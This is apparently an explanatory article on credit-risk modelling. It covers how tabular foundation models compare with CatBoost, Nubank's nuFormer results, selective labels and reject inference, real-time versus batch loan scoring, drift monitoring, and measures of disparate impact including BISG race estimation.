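Tabular foundation models have a larger advantage when a lender has little data. The researchers cut nine large datasets down to various sizes and retested the models. With 750 loans, TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 0.700, compared with 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. With 30,000 loans, its lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 to 0.009. New lenders and banks launching new products therefore have the most to gain from these models.

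In a second experiment, they removed defaulters from six large datasets until the default rate had fallen from 15% to 0.25%.

| Default rate | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

All the models got worse, but CatBoost declined most and ended up below logistic regression. Decision trees divide the defaulters into smaller and smaller groups, which soon contain too few to learn from. However, the results at the lowest default rates are noisy. In the smallest of the six datasets, which has 30,000 customers, a default rate of 0.25% leaves about 59 defaulters in total and about 12 in each test. CatBoost also used its default settings in both experiments, and tuning might have closed part of the gap. A large portfolio with defaulters removed may also differ from one in which few people default to begin with.

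TabPFN-3's average predicted probability of default was lower than the actual default rate in all 14 datasets, by a mean of 1.42 percentage points. AUC does not measure this weakness. TabICLv2 underpredicted in 13 datasets, by 0.68 points on average across all 14. CatBoost tended to overpredict, by 1.27 points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average.

The consequences of underpredicting PDs depend on how the lender uses them. If TabPFN-3 assigns a PD of 24.6% to an applicant whose true PD is 26%, and the lender approves the $10,000 loan because its break-even PD is 25%, the expected loss is $80. Mistakes this close to the cutoff cost little. But a bank also adds up PDs to decide how much to set aside for losses. With 10,000 such loans and a true default rate of 22.1%, the average across the benchmark, it should expect 2,210 defaults, but an underprediction of 1.42 points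 would lead it to plan for 2,068. At $6,000 per default, it would set aside about $850,000 too little.

Despite this bias, TabPFN-3 had the best Brier score, at 0.125 compared with 0.133 for CatBoost. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the PD and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better. Recalibration after training should remove much of the bias, and banks that use PDs to calculate losses normally calibrate them anyway. Baesens and colleagues note that researchers still need to check whether the usual calibration methods work when there are few defaults to calibrate against.

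### nuFormer's accuracy at Nubank

The benchmark covers models that read tables. For transaction models in production, the best-documented result is still from Nubank, where nuFormer achieved a 1.25% relative increase in AUC over the bank's LightGBM model. Braithwaite and colleagues do not publish the AUC itself, so the absolute gain can't be calculated. If LightGBM's AUC was 0.80, nuFormer's was 0.81, which means it ordered 10 more pairs correctly per 1,000. If LightGBM's AUC was 0.70, the gain was about 9 pairs per 1,000.

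In the same relative terms, TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost by about 2%. This doesn't make TabPFN-3 the better choice for Nubank, because the two results involve different borrowers, inputs and baselines. Nubank trained its trees on 203 million rows, far more than any dataset in the benchmark contains, and TabPFN-3's lead tends to shrink as datasets grow.

According to Braithwaite and colleagues, the 1.25% improvement was three times what Nubank usually gets from a successful new model. Earlier improvements had come from adding new sources of data, whereas nuFormer made better use of records the bank already had. The same method raised AUC by 1.81% for credit default in a second country and by 2.23% for another lending task in the first country.

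nuFormer's lead also held steady in the six-month test described earlier. However, the published chart shows only the difference between the models. Both could have become less accurate at the same rate without the chart showing it. Six months is also too short to include a full economic cycle, so the test doesn't tell us how nuFormer would perform in a recession that changed people's spending and their ability to repay at the same time.

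After the bank began using nuFormer, it recorded a 32% increase in what the paper calls a long-term surrogate metric, about as much as the bank normally gains in a year. A surrogate is an early indicator used in place of a result that takes longer to observe, here presumably late payments. The paper doesn't define the metric or explain how the researchers separated nuFormer's effect from other changes. The increase is evidence that the bank was pleased with the model, but people outside the bank can't convert it into defaults avoided or money saved.

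### Nubank's 70% reduction in risk

In a press release on May 7, 2026, Nubank (2026) credited nuFormer with a 70% reduction in risk "for an equivalent population", compared with previous generations of its models. At first sight, such a large reduction is hard to reconcile with a 1.25% improvement in AUC.

AUC measures how well a model ranks all customers, regardless of any cutoff. A reduction in risk presumably means fewer defaults or smaller losses within some group, so it depends on the bank's cutoff and on which customers are counted. A small improvement in ranking can produce a larger percentage fall in defaults, because a good model already leaves few defaulters among approved customers.

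A rough calculation suggests that this effect is far too small. It assumes that 10% of customers would default, that the bank approves the safest half, and that the scores of defaulters and repayers follow two bell curves of equal width. The table shows how the default rate among approved customers changes as AUC rises.

| AUC | Default rate among approved customers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.8% | – |
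| 0.81 | 2.6% | About 8% |
| 0.91 | 0.8% | About 70% |

If the bank approved only the safest fifth of applicants, raising AUC from 0.80 to 0.81 would cut defaults by about 11%. Other assumptions would give somewhat different results, but cutting defaults by 70% across all approved customers would normally require a far larger improvement in AUC than Nubank's researchers reported.

The 70% could still be correct for a narrower group. Suppose the old and new models each approve 1,000 customers, 980 of whom are the same. If 10 of the 20 customers approved only by the old model default, compared with 3 of the 20 approved only by the new one, defaults fall by 70% where the models disagree. If another 60 default among the 980 approved by both, total defaults fall from 70 to 63, or by 10%. Alternatively, "previous generations" may cover several rounds of improvement, while the 1.25% compares nuFormer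 with only the latest model before it.

Nubank doesn't say how it defined risk, which customers it compared, over what period, or against which model. The release reports that write-offs, the debts a bank gives up on collecting, were stable at 2.8% to 2.9% of the loan book in the last quarter of 2025, but this neither confirms nor refutes the 70% figure. Nubank says it used the better model to extend more credit while keeping its risk standards unchanged. If so, one would expect steady write-offs. Its loan book also grew by about 40% in a year, and rapid growth holds down the write-off rate for a while because new loans have had little time to go bad. The 1.25% figure is the better guide to nuFormer's accuracy because it has a stated baseline, label and test set.

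### Missing outcomes for refused applicants

Even a well-documented AUC may not apply to all of a lender's applicants. A lender sees repayment only for the applicants it accepted, so it usually tests its models on them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The loans of Monedo, a financial technology company that lent small sums in Spain, show how different the two populations can be. *Fighting Sampling Bias* reports that 39% of the borrowers Monedo accepted in the normal way fell at least three months behind. The company also approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused, and 66% of those borrowers fell that far behind. Monedo historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. At an approval rate of 30%, these figures imply that about 78% of the people it refused would have fallen at least three months behind.

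Approving applicants at random gives the clearest evidence, but it is expensive. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans went bad. If each was for $375, the average in the paper's profit simulation, the lender stood to lose nearly $490,000 on them before any recoveries. That cost helps explain why most studies of the problem have had to judge their methods on accepted applicants.

Selective labels affect AUC as well as the default rate. The three groups of 100 applicants used earlier had 5, 20 and 40 defaulters, and the model's AUC over all 300 was 0.73. If the lender approves only the low-risk and medium-risk groups, it observes a default rate of 12.5% instead of 21.7%. It also measures an AUC of only 0.67, because the applicants who were easiest to identify as risky are missing from the data. But *Fighting Sampling Bias* warns that tests on accepted applicants tend to overstate how well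 a scorecard will perform on everyone who applies. Because the error can go in either direction, a lender can't correct the figure with a fixed adjustment, and the model that performs best on past borrowers may not be the best for new applicants.

### What reject inference can recover

How much reject inference helps depends on how well the lender can guess the missing outcomes. Suppose 1,000 people apply. The lender accepts 600, of whom 60 default, and refuses 400. A model trained on the 600 gives the refused applicants an average probability of default of 25%. The lender doesn't know that 40% of them would have defaulted.

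| Treatment of the 400 refused applicants | Defaulters assumed among them | Default rate in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | – | 10% |
| Use the model's PDs | 100 | 16% |
| Assume they are 1.5 times as risky as the model predicts | 150 | 21% |
| Count all of them as defaulters | 400 | 46% |
| True outcome | 160 | 22% |

The second row improves on ignoring the refused applicants but still falls short. The third row comes close only because 1.5 happens to be a good guess. The lender could not determine from its data whether to use 1.5, 1.2 or 3.

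The accuracy of the model's PDs for refused applicants depends on why the lender refused them. If the lender relied only on information that the new model also has, accepted and refused applicants with the same information should default at similar rates. The model can then learn from the accepted ones, at least where the two groups overlap. But if a loan officer refused people because of court judgments that are missing from the model's data, those applicants are riskier than accepted ones with otherwise identical data, and the model's PDs for them will be too low. Lenders often cannot tell which case applies, because nobody recorded the reasons for old decisions.

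*Fighting Sampling Bias* proposes a more cautious version of reject inference, in four steps:

1. Set aside the refused applicants who look least like accepted ones, since the model has little basis for judging them, and those who look most like accepted ones, since they add little.
2. Use a simple logistic regression to score a random sample of the rest. Label only those with very high or very low PDs, and add more defaulters than repayers.
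3. Train XGBoost on the enlarged data.
4. Repeat until accuracy stops improving.

The logistic regression assigns the labels because it is less prone to extreme PDs than boosted trees and can extend a trend beyond the range of the accepted applicants. The researchers tested the method on Monedo's random loans and concluded that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a model.

They had more success changing how lenders test models. For each refused applicant, a computer draws a random outcome using the PD from an earlier scorecard, so someone with a PD of 30% counts as a defaulter in about 30% of the draws. It then calculates AUC, or any other measure, on accepted and refused applicants together, and averages the result over many draws. The simulated outcomes are imperfect, but the test includes the whole range of applicants. Using this method to choose the approval rate increased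 estimated profit by about 8%. The difference makes sense because reject inference can add little real information to the training data, whereas a better test can stop a lender from relying on a misleading accuracy figure and approving too many people.

Neither method removes the uncertainty about today's neural networks, because the paper's experiments used XGBoost and the results might differ for a tabular foundation model. Baesens and colleagues say such a model might suit a lender's data poorly, partly because the outcomes of refused applicants are missing.

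### Thin credit files and unequal accuracy

An average AUC can also hide large differences between groups of applicants. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied these differences among American mortgage applicants. They linked 2009–2017 credit records for 50 million anonymised people, from the credit bureau TransUnion, to property records and a marketing database of names and addresses. They used names and addresses to infer whether each person belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and defined low-income applicants as those in the bottom quarter by estimated income.

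They faced selective labels too, since a person who is refused a mortgage can't default on it. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan or credit card, so the researchers instead checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on a card, car loan or home-equity loan within 24 months of applying for the mortgage. Among approved applicants, this measure was closely related to default on the mortgage itself.

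The researchers then tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes. If AUC were 0.85 for non-minority applicants, for example, it would be about 0.79 for minority applicants. The score would then order about 60 fewer pairs correctly per 1,000, which is four times TabPFN-3's average lead over CatBoost.

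A credit score can be less accurate for a group without being systematically too low, because random errors raise some people's scores and lower others'. These errors weaken the link between score and default, since more of the low and high scores are mistakes. The researchers found this weaker link among minority and low-income applicants. Their simulations show that noise alone can make the same score correspond to different default rates in different groups, even if the score does not systematically favour any of them.

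The model might be less accurate for these groups because it fits them badly, for example if most of its training data comes from other people, or because their credit files contain less useful information. To find out, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, with up to 219 variables from the credit file. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the smaller groups more weight reduced the accuracy gap by much.

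Differences in the contents of the files explained about half of the gap. Minority and low-income applicants more often had thin files, with few loans or a short history, and more often had a past default or only one type of loan. Files like these are less useful for predicting what will happen next. The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past default on record. The researchers suggest that some of these people's missed payments may never reach a credit bureau, and that their finances may be harder to predict, for instance because they are more exposed to sudden shocks.

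Better algorithms can't make up for missing information. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants with identical files, each showing one credit card opened six months ago, of whom ten will default. Any model that uses only the file must give all 100 the same probability of default, and the most accurate estimate is 10%. If the lender's cutoff is 8%, it refuses everyone, including the 90 who would have repaid. A deeper network can't tell these applicants apart either. Pretraining on other tables might improve the estimate, but it can't reveal which ten will default.

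New information can help the lender tell these applicants apart. Suppose bank records show that 50 of the applicants regularly keep money in their accounts until payday and 50 do not, and that one person in the first group will default and nine in the second. The PDs are now 2% and 18%, and the lender can approve the first 50. Transaction models could help people with thin files in this way, provided the lender can obtain their bank records. Blattner and Nelson did not test neural networks or bank data, so their study is stronger evidence that thin files contain too little information than that any particular remedy would work.

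They also estimated how much the missing information matters for approvals, using the timing of examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a US law that encourages banks to serve their whole local community. Banks approve more mortgages shortly before an examination, and the extra borrowers are people they would otherwise have narrowly refused. The more these borrowers' default rate exceeds the average borrower's, the better the bank's information must be at separating safe applicants from risky ones, and a rate close to the average means the information must be poor.

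The researchers used this and other evidence to model lenders' decisions. They estimated that the standard deviation of the random error in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making the scores equally precise would reduce the gap in approval rates by up to half, even if no one's actual risk of default changed. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders now refuse even though lending to them makes economic sense.

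Without better information, lenders can keep refusing an applicant for having a thin credit file, because each refusal denies the applicant a loan that would have added to the file.

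## How a loan application is scored in real time

"Real time" can refer to the decision or to the computation behind it. A lender makes a decision in real time if the applicant gets an answer within a few seconds of applying. It computes the score in real time, or online, if it runs the model after the application arrives. In batch scoring, the lender instead runs the model on a schedule, stores the results and looks up a customer's score when it needs one.

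A bank can answer a loan request in well under a second by using a score it computed the night before. A lender that runs its model as soon as an application arrives may still take three days to reply if an employee has to check a pay slip. Scores computed in real time can also rely on outdated data, because credit bureau files lag behind events and may not yet show a payment the applicant missed last month.

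### From application to answer

Suppose someone applies on a phone for the $10,000 loan from earlier examples. The lender first checks that the applicant is a real person, that the name, address and phone number belong together, and that the same device hasn't just sent dozens of other applications. These checks usually come early so that the lender doesn't pay for a credit report on an invented person. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing from an American company that arranges loans for banks and investors, lists identity checks, income checks and fraud detection among the uses of its models. Upstart also looks for loan stacking, taking out several loans in quick succession before the lenders can see one another's loans.

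Next the lender requests the applicant's file from a credit bureau and, with the applicant's permission, records from their bank. It converts these, along with any data it already holds, into the model's inputs and runs the model to get a PD. It then applies its policy rules, though some lenders check the simplest ones, such as a minimum age, before they pay for any data. If the application passes the rules and the PD is below the cutoff, the lender sets the loan's size and price.

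If the lender refuses the application, it works out the main reasons while it still has the exact inputs. Either way, it should log those inputs, the PD, the model and rule versions, and the decision. Otherwise, nobody can reliably reconstruct the decision a year later, when the model and the applicant's file have both changed.

The table gives a plausible timeline. The times for outside checks and data, and for the final steps, are assumptions. The other two times are close to published figures for a large payment model.

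| Step | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Identity and fraud checks | 800 |
| Bureau and bank-data requests, sent together | 2,500 |
| Looking up and calculating the model's inputs | 60 |
| Running the model | 50 |
| Rules, price, reasons and logging | 40 |
| Total | 3,450 |

The model accounts for about 1.4% of the wait. Doubling its speed would save 25 milliseconds, while a bank that replied one second sooner would save forty times as much. Sending the two data requests at the same time also helps, because the lender then waits only for the slower reply.

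Small models can score a loan application in well under a millisecond. Berloff, Koptev and Malkov (2026), in *Analog Optical Inference on Million-Record Mortgage Data*, timed models that predict whether a lender approved a mortgage, using 19 facts about each application. On an ordinary processor, XGBoost took 190 microseconds (millionths of a second) to score one application, and a small neural network took 11.8 microseconds. A lender's own model may have hundreds of inputs and take longer, but applicants wouldn't notice unless it were thousands of times slower.

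The applicant may also wait after the decision. FICO (2024), which sells decision software as well as credit scores, reports that GXS Bank in Singapore makes credit decisions in milliseconds and issues most loans within three minutes of approval. If a person has to check documents, that can add hours or days.

### Scoring customers overnight

Nubank runs nuFormer, its model that combines transaction and tabular data, on its entire customer base in a daily batch job. Braithwaite and colleagues report that scoring more than 100 million customers typically takes about five hours on 60 A100s, a type of high-end graphics processor. That is about 11 milliseconds of processor time per customer. Each processor scores 22 customers at once, so each group of 22 takes roughly a quarter of a second.

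At that speed, Nubank could probably run the model while a customer waited, but batch scoring makes better use of the hardware. An online service needs enough processors on standby for its busiest minute, and they sit idle for much of the night. Processors are also more efficient when they score many customers at once. In the tests by Berloff and colleagues, XGBoost's time on the ordinary processor fell from 190 microseconds for a single application to 3.7 per application in a batch. For a single application, the small network took 39 microseconds on a graphics processor and 11.8 on the ordinary one, because starting each job on a graphics processor takes a fixed amount of time.

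Batch scoring also lets the lender inspect all the scores before using any of them. If the average PD has doubled overnight, staff can keep using yesterday's scores while they find out why. The drawback is that the lender also scores the many customers who won't need a credit decision that day.

Stored scores suit nuFormer because the model scores existing customers. Nubank (2026) announced in June that nuFormer was live in its largest credit segment in Brazil and expanding to personal loans and to Mexico and Colombia. Stored scores would also work in these expansions, but only for existing customers.

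A stored score can be more than a day out of date. If a nightly batch job reads the data at midnight and finishes at 5 a.m., then just before the next job finishes, the bank is still using scores based on data that is 29 hours old. A day's delay usually matters little when forecasting default over the next six months, but it matters a great deal if the customer took out three loans elsewhere that afternoon. A lender can therefore combine last night's score with new fraud checks. It could also store only the transformer's embedding of the payment history and run the small final network online with up-to-date table columns.

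### Scoring each request within 250 milliseconds

Stored scores are less useful for card payments, because much of the evidence of fraud is in the payment itself. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Ant International, a payments company, runs online for each card payment. The model scores payment risk, such as fraud, and is not used to decide on loans, but its timings are a useful guide to how quickly a lender could run a large transaction model online.

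When a payment arrives, one system calculates the model's inputs from it and retrieves the past transactions of the user, the card and the device. A second system runs the model, and a third combines the model's score with the company's rules and decides what to do. The whole process must finish within 250 milliseconds.

| Part of the process | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Limit for the whole process | 250 |
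| Retrieving past transactions, typical time | 50–60 |
| Limit for the model service | 120 |
| Model, average time | 47 |
| Model, time within which 95% of requests finish | 56 |
| Model, time within which 99% of requests finish | 80 |

Retrieving the data takes slightly longer than running the model, which uses about 1.7 billion weights per task, roughly five times as many as nuFormer's transformer contains. The slowest requests matter more than the average because the time limit applies to every payment. The model takes longer than 80 milliseconds on one request in 100.

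Even Antom does some of its work in batches. One part of the model summarises each user's connections to other users, and Ant International computes those summaries in advance and looks them up when a payment arrives. A lender can likewise compute the slow-changing parts of its own model overnight and the rest on request. It also has more time than a shop checkout, since most borrowers will wait a few seconds for an answer.

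### How many loans involve no staff

Upstart reports that 91% of the loans on its platform in the second quarter of 2026 were fully automated, compared with 92% a year earlier. For personal loans, "fully automated" means that no Upstart employee had to act between the applicant's first rate request and the release of the funds. For car loans and home equity lines of credit, the company counts only the steps up to approval, because local requirements and outside parties can require human action before the funds are released.

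The 91% automation rate is a share of loans made, not of all applications. Upstart made 558,014 loans that quarter, and only about one in five genuine rate requests led to a loan. Those who did not get a loan include people the system refused, people who disliked the offer and people who gave up.

The share of loans approved automatically can make the process look more automated than it is when applicants give up partway through. Suppose 100 applicants qualify, and the system approves 80 of them automatically but asks the other 20 for documents that an employee must check. If 72 of the first group take the loan and only 7 of the second group finish the paperwork, the lender makes 79 loans, 91% of them automatically, even though it required documents from 20% of the applicants who qualified.

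In a 2024 press release, MYbank, an online bank in China for small businesses and farmers, advertises "310" lending, which means three minutes to apply, one second to approve and zero human interaction. The bank reports an average loan of 72,000 yuan, or about $10,000. The one-second figure covers only the approval step, and the bank doesn't say in the release how much of that second the model takes or whether the bank computes some scores in advance.

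### Missing and mismatched inputs

A model's accuracy in testing carries over to real applications only if the lender calculates the inputs the same way in both cases. Engineers call a mismatch training-serving skew. It arises easily because developers usually build training data from a large historical database, while a separate program prepares the inputs for live applications.

Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.5 to an applicant's total for each recent overdraft. An applicant with two overdrafts has a total of −1 and a PD of 27%, so the lender refuses the $10,000 loan at its cutoff of 25%. If the request for bank data times out and the live program records zero overdrafts instead of marking the number as unknown, the total falls to −2 and the PD to 12%, and the lender approves the loan. The model has worked as designed, and no error message appears.

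The best protection is to save the inputs the model received and later recalculate them with the training program, using the records as they stood at the time. If the two sets of inputs differ, at least one program is wrong. Nubank's snapshots of customer records, described earlier, serve a related purpose.

A lender also needs a plan for data that never arrives, such as switching to a simpler model that doesn't use the missing source. Zhao and Cochran, for example, built models with and without bank data, and a lender could keep the bureau-only version as a backup. The backup needs its own calibration and perhaps a stricter cutoff. Applicants with something to hide may learn to trigger it by refusing access to their accounts. If an applicant has a thin credit file, the bureau data alone may be too limited to support an approval, so asking them to try again in an hour may be fairer than refusing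 them.

### Drift and late repayment data

A model can also lose accuracy because the world changes after training, which is known as drift. Even if a lender approves a loan in one second, it has to wait months to learn whether the decision was good. In the meantime, it can check whether current applicants and data resemble those in the training set.

Braithwaite and colleagues describe monitoring at Nubank that checks both single fields and overall patterns. The field checks should detect a change in how a shop's name appears on statements, and the overall checks should detect a general fall in spending.

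One common way to turn such comparisons into an alarm is the population stability index. The lender divides customers into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of customers in band *i* during training and aᵢ is the share now. If 50% of applicants used to fall into the low-risk band, 30% into the medium and 20% into the high, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%, the index is 0.24. By a widely used rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves investigation and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift.

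This kind of alarm can go off when nothing is wrong, for example when a new advertisement attracts different applicants. It can also miss a failing model, because applicants with the same inputs may become more or less likely to default. Upstart estimated that economic conditions in June 2026 were raising the repayment risk of its personal loans about 50% above its baseline. If such an increase takes a borrower's PD from 20% to 30%, the expected result of the $10,000 loan changes from a $400 profit to a $400 loss, even though the borrower's file is unchanged.

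Only repayments can settle the matter, and they arrive slowly. In the same filing, Upstart still expected personal loans made between April 2023 and March 2024, and in the last three months of 2024, to earn less than their target returns. It expected later loans to meet their targets, and credited more cautious lending, a steadier economy and better models. A lender can't tell from returns how much each factor contributed. Missed first payments give an earlier warning, but not about borrowers who get into trouble later, for example in month eight.

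Developers can now change models much faster than they can check them on new loans. Nubank says it has cut its research team's experimentation cycle from months to one day by automating tests of new techniques on its own data. Those tests use past customers whose outcomes the bank already knows, so they can't show how today's decisions will turn out.

### Errors at scale, shadow runs and manual referral

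A change to a lender's model affects everyone who applies from then on, while a loan officer's mistake affects only that officer's applicants. In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart's models cut approvals and raised interest rates in response to economic data, and Barchart reports that management blamed this caution for a lower share of applicants taking out loans. The caution may have been justified, but a fault in the data could affect lending just as quickly. Upstart made about 6,100 loans a day in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace a fault that went unnoticed over a weekend could affect more than 12,000 loans.

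Lenders can catch some faults with a shadow run, in which a new model scores live applications without affecting decisions. Han and colleagues describe a shadow run for Antom, a model that scores payments. From June 8 to August 2, 2026, Ant International randomly assigned payments to Antom and two older models but did not act on their scores. It later checked which payments had gone bad. The 0.5% of payments that Antom scored as riskiest included 30% of the bad ones, compared with 17% and 7% for the older models. From August 3 to October 14, the models made real decisions. The share of money lost to chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a dispute, was 28% lower under Antom than under the weaker of the older models.

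A lender can copy only part of this method. Ant International could let the payments through and soon learn which were bad, but a lender would have to approve every applicant and wait months to learn who repaid. In a normal shadow run, the lender sees repayment only for applicants the old model approved, a problem called selective labels. It can't learn how the applicants whom only the new model would accept would repay, and they are often the reason for switching. The lender can still find practical faults within days. If the new model would approve 80% of applicants where the old one approves 60%, staff can check for a missing input before any money is lent on the new model's decisions.

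As a last safeguard, a lender can refer an application to a person if the score is borderline, data is missing, inputs are unusual, or the main model and the fallback disagree widely. European law gives some applicants a right to human review of an automated decision.

Staff time limits how many applications a lender can refer for manual review. If Upstart's employees handled 9% of 6,100 loans a day and spent 20 minutes on each, they would need about 183 hours a day, or 23 people working eight-hour days. Referring 30% would take about 76 people. Applicants for small loans also expect a quick answer, and some would go elsewhere if they had to wait.

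Human review is a weaker check if the reviewer sees the computer's recommendation first. Fintech News Singapore reports that MYbank has an AI assistant that recommends credit decisions. In one case it recommended a credit line of 1.5 million yuan, about 20 times the bank's average loan. Over five months, agreement between the assistant and human credit officers rose from 39% to 90%. The assistant may have improved, or the officers may have started to follow it. To find out which, the bank could ask officers to decide some cases before they see the recommendation, then compare both decisions with what borrowers repay.

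## Disparate impact and how it is measured

A model can apply the same formula to everyone and still approve one group much less often than another. Lenders, courts and researchers measure such gaps in several ways, and one measure can show a large disparity where another shows none.

### Four measures on one table

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for the $10,000 loan from the earlier examples. The model gives each applicant one of three PDs, and the lender approves everyone below its 25% cutoff. The table also shows whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which no lender could know.

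| PD | Decision | Group A applicants | Of whom would repay | Group B applicants | Of whom would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Approve | 600 | 540 | 420 | 378 |
| 30% | Refuse | 300 | 210 | 160 | 112 |
| 50% | Refuse | 100 | 50 | 420 | 210 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 700 |

The adverse impact ratio is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 42% of the protected group and 60% of the comparison group, the ratio is 0.70. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and many lenders have borrowed this "four-fifths rule", but it isn't a legal threshold for credit. The ratio can make a gap look small when approval rates are high. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 92% of another has a ratio of 0.94, although it refuses the second group four times as often.

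The standardized mean difference compares scores instead of decisions. It is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. Here the average PD is 20% in group A and 30% in group B, and the standard deviation is 16.8 percentage points, so the difference is 0.59. A lender can calculate it before choosing a cutoff and use the same formula for interest rates or credit limits. However, it also counts differences that affect nobody's approval, such as the one between PDs of 40% and 50%.

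Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of good borrowers, meaning people who would repay, in each group. The lender approves 540 of group A's 800 good borrowers, or 67.5%, and 378 of group B's 700, or 54%. It therefore fails to meet equal opportunity, with a gap of 13.5 percentage points.

The fourth measure compares default rates among approved applicants. Sixty of A's 600 borrowers default and 42 of B's 420, which is 10% in both groups, so this measure shows no disparity. But a lender can hold two groups to different standards and still get equal default rates. Suppose it approves A's applicants up to a PD of 18% and B's only up to 10%. If half of A's borrowers have a PD of 2% and half have 18%, while all of B's have 10%, both groups default at 10%, even though the lender refuses people in B who are safer than many it accepts in A.

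The measures also need different data. The first two need only applications, scores and decisions. The default rate among approved applicants needs repayment records too, and equal opportunity needs both repayment records and reject inference.

Small samples add noise to every measure. If only 50 people from each group applied and the lender approved 30 from one group and 21 from the other, the adverse impact ratio would still be 0.70, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 14. With 1,000 applicants per group and the same approval rates, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

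### Why the measures conflict

The two groups in the table have different base rates: 80% of A's applicants would repay, compared with 70% of B's. Call this share *r*. Let *T* be the share of good borrowers the lender approves, and *d* the default rate among everyone it approves. Approved good borrowers are then a fraction *rT* of the group, and they make up 1 − *d* of its approvals, so

approval rate = rT / (1 − d).

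For group A this gives 0.8 × 0.675 / 0.9 = 60%, and for group B 0.7 × 0.54 / 0.9 = 42%. If the lender equalised both *T* and *d*, the approval rates would still be proportional to *r*, and the adverse impact ratio would be 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Even a perfect model, which approved everyone who would repay and nobody else, would have that ratio. When base rates differ, a lender that approves any good borrowers cannot have equal approval rates, equal opportunity and equal default rates together.

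The formula also splits the observed ratio of 0.70 into 0.875, from the difference in base rates, times 0.80, from the lower share of good borrowers approved in group B (54% divided by 67.5%). The model is no worse at judging group B, since it is calibrated in both groups and its AUC is 0.71 within A and 0.73 within B. The approved share is lower mainly because far more of B's applicants have a PD of 50%. The half of them who would repay account for 210 of the 322 good borrowers in B whom the lender refuses.

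Alexandra Chouldechova and a team led by Jon Kleinberg separately published the best-known proofs of this kind in 2016 and 2017. They showed that when base rates differ between two groups, an imperfect model cannot give predictions that mean the same thing in both groups and also make each kind of error equally often in both. In the table, the two kinds of error are refusing good borrowers and approving people who will default. The lender approves 30% of A's future defaulters and only 14% of B's, so group B gets fewer mistaken approvals as well as more mistaken refusals.

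A lender could reach each goal by approving more of group B's applicants, starting with the safest of those it now refuses. The next table shows the results if group A's approvals stayed the same. The cost is the expected loss on the extra loans. For comparison, the total expected profit under the single cutoff is $1,224,000.

| Goal | Approved in B | Adverse impact ratio | Good borrowers approved in B | Default rate among B's approved | Cost |
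|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff for both groups | 420 | 0.70 | 54% | 10% | – |
| Equal opportunity | 555 | 0.93 | 67.5% | 14.9% | $54,000 |
| Equal approval rates | 600 | 1.00 | 71.4% | 16.7% | $104,000 |

US lenders can't normally choose either of the last two rows, because setting a different cutoff for each group is disparate treatment. A more generous cutoff for everyone doesn't help in this case either. At 35%, the lender would approve 900 of A's applicants and 580 of B's, and the ratio would fall to 0.64, because more of A's applicants than B's have a PD of 30%. To narrow the gap lawfully, a lender therefore usually has to look for a different model or different inputs.

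Choosing a measure requires a judgment about fairness that can't be made by mathematics alone. Equal default rates suit people who think a loan decision should depend only on estimated risk. Equal opportunity suits those who worry most about creditworthy applicants being rejected. Equal approval rates suit those who doubt that the base rates are a fair starting point, perhaps because past discrimination left one group with less wealth to fall back on.

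### Estimating race from surname and address

Most US lenders don't know the race of the people who apply for credit cards, car loans or personal loans, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), generally bars them from asking. Mortgages are the main exception. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B didn't change the provisions on what lenders may ask, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group.

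Lenders and regulators therefore often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with census figures on how people with a given surname divide among racial and ethnic groups, and then adjusts them for where the applicant lives:

P(g | s, n) = P(g | s) P(n | g) / Σₕ P(h | s) P(n | h)

Here *g* is a group, *s* the surname, *n* the neighbourhood, and the sum runs over all groups *h*. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 members of group B and 1 in every 10,000 of group A. The probability that the applicant belongs to B is then (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, which is only roughly true.

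BISG is better at identifying Hispanic and Asian Americans, many of whom have distinctive surnames, than at telling Black and White Americans apart. For the latter two groups it relies heavily on neighbourhood, so it tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly White areas. It can also misclassify people who took a spouse's surname.

These mistakes can make the measured disparity larger or smaller than the true one. In the two-group table, suppose the lender assigns each person to the more likely group and misclassifies a random 20% of each group. The people it labels A are then 800 from A and 200 from B. It approved 56.4% of them and 45.6% of those it labels B. The measured ratio is 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule, while the true ratio is 0.70.

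Now suppose the lender labels everyone in group A correctly but identifies only 600 of group B's 1,000 applicants, those who live in mostly B neighbourhoods. If these 600 are poorer than the other 400 and the lender approved only 35% of them, it approved 52.5% of the 400 it missed. The measured ratio is 0.60, which makes the disparity look larger than it is.

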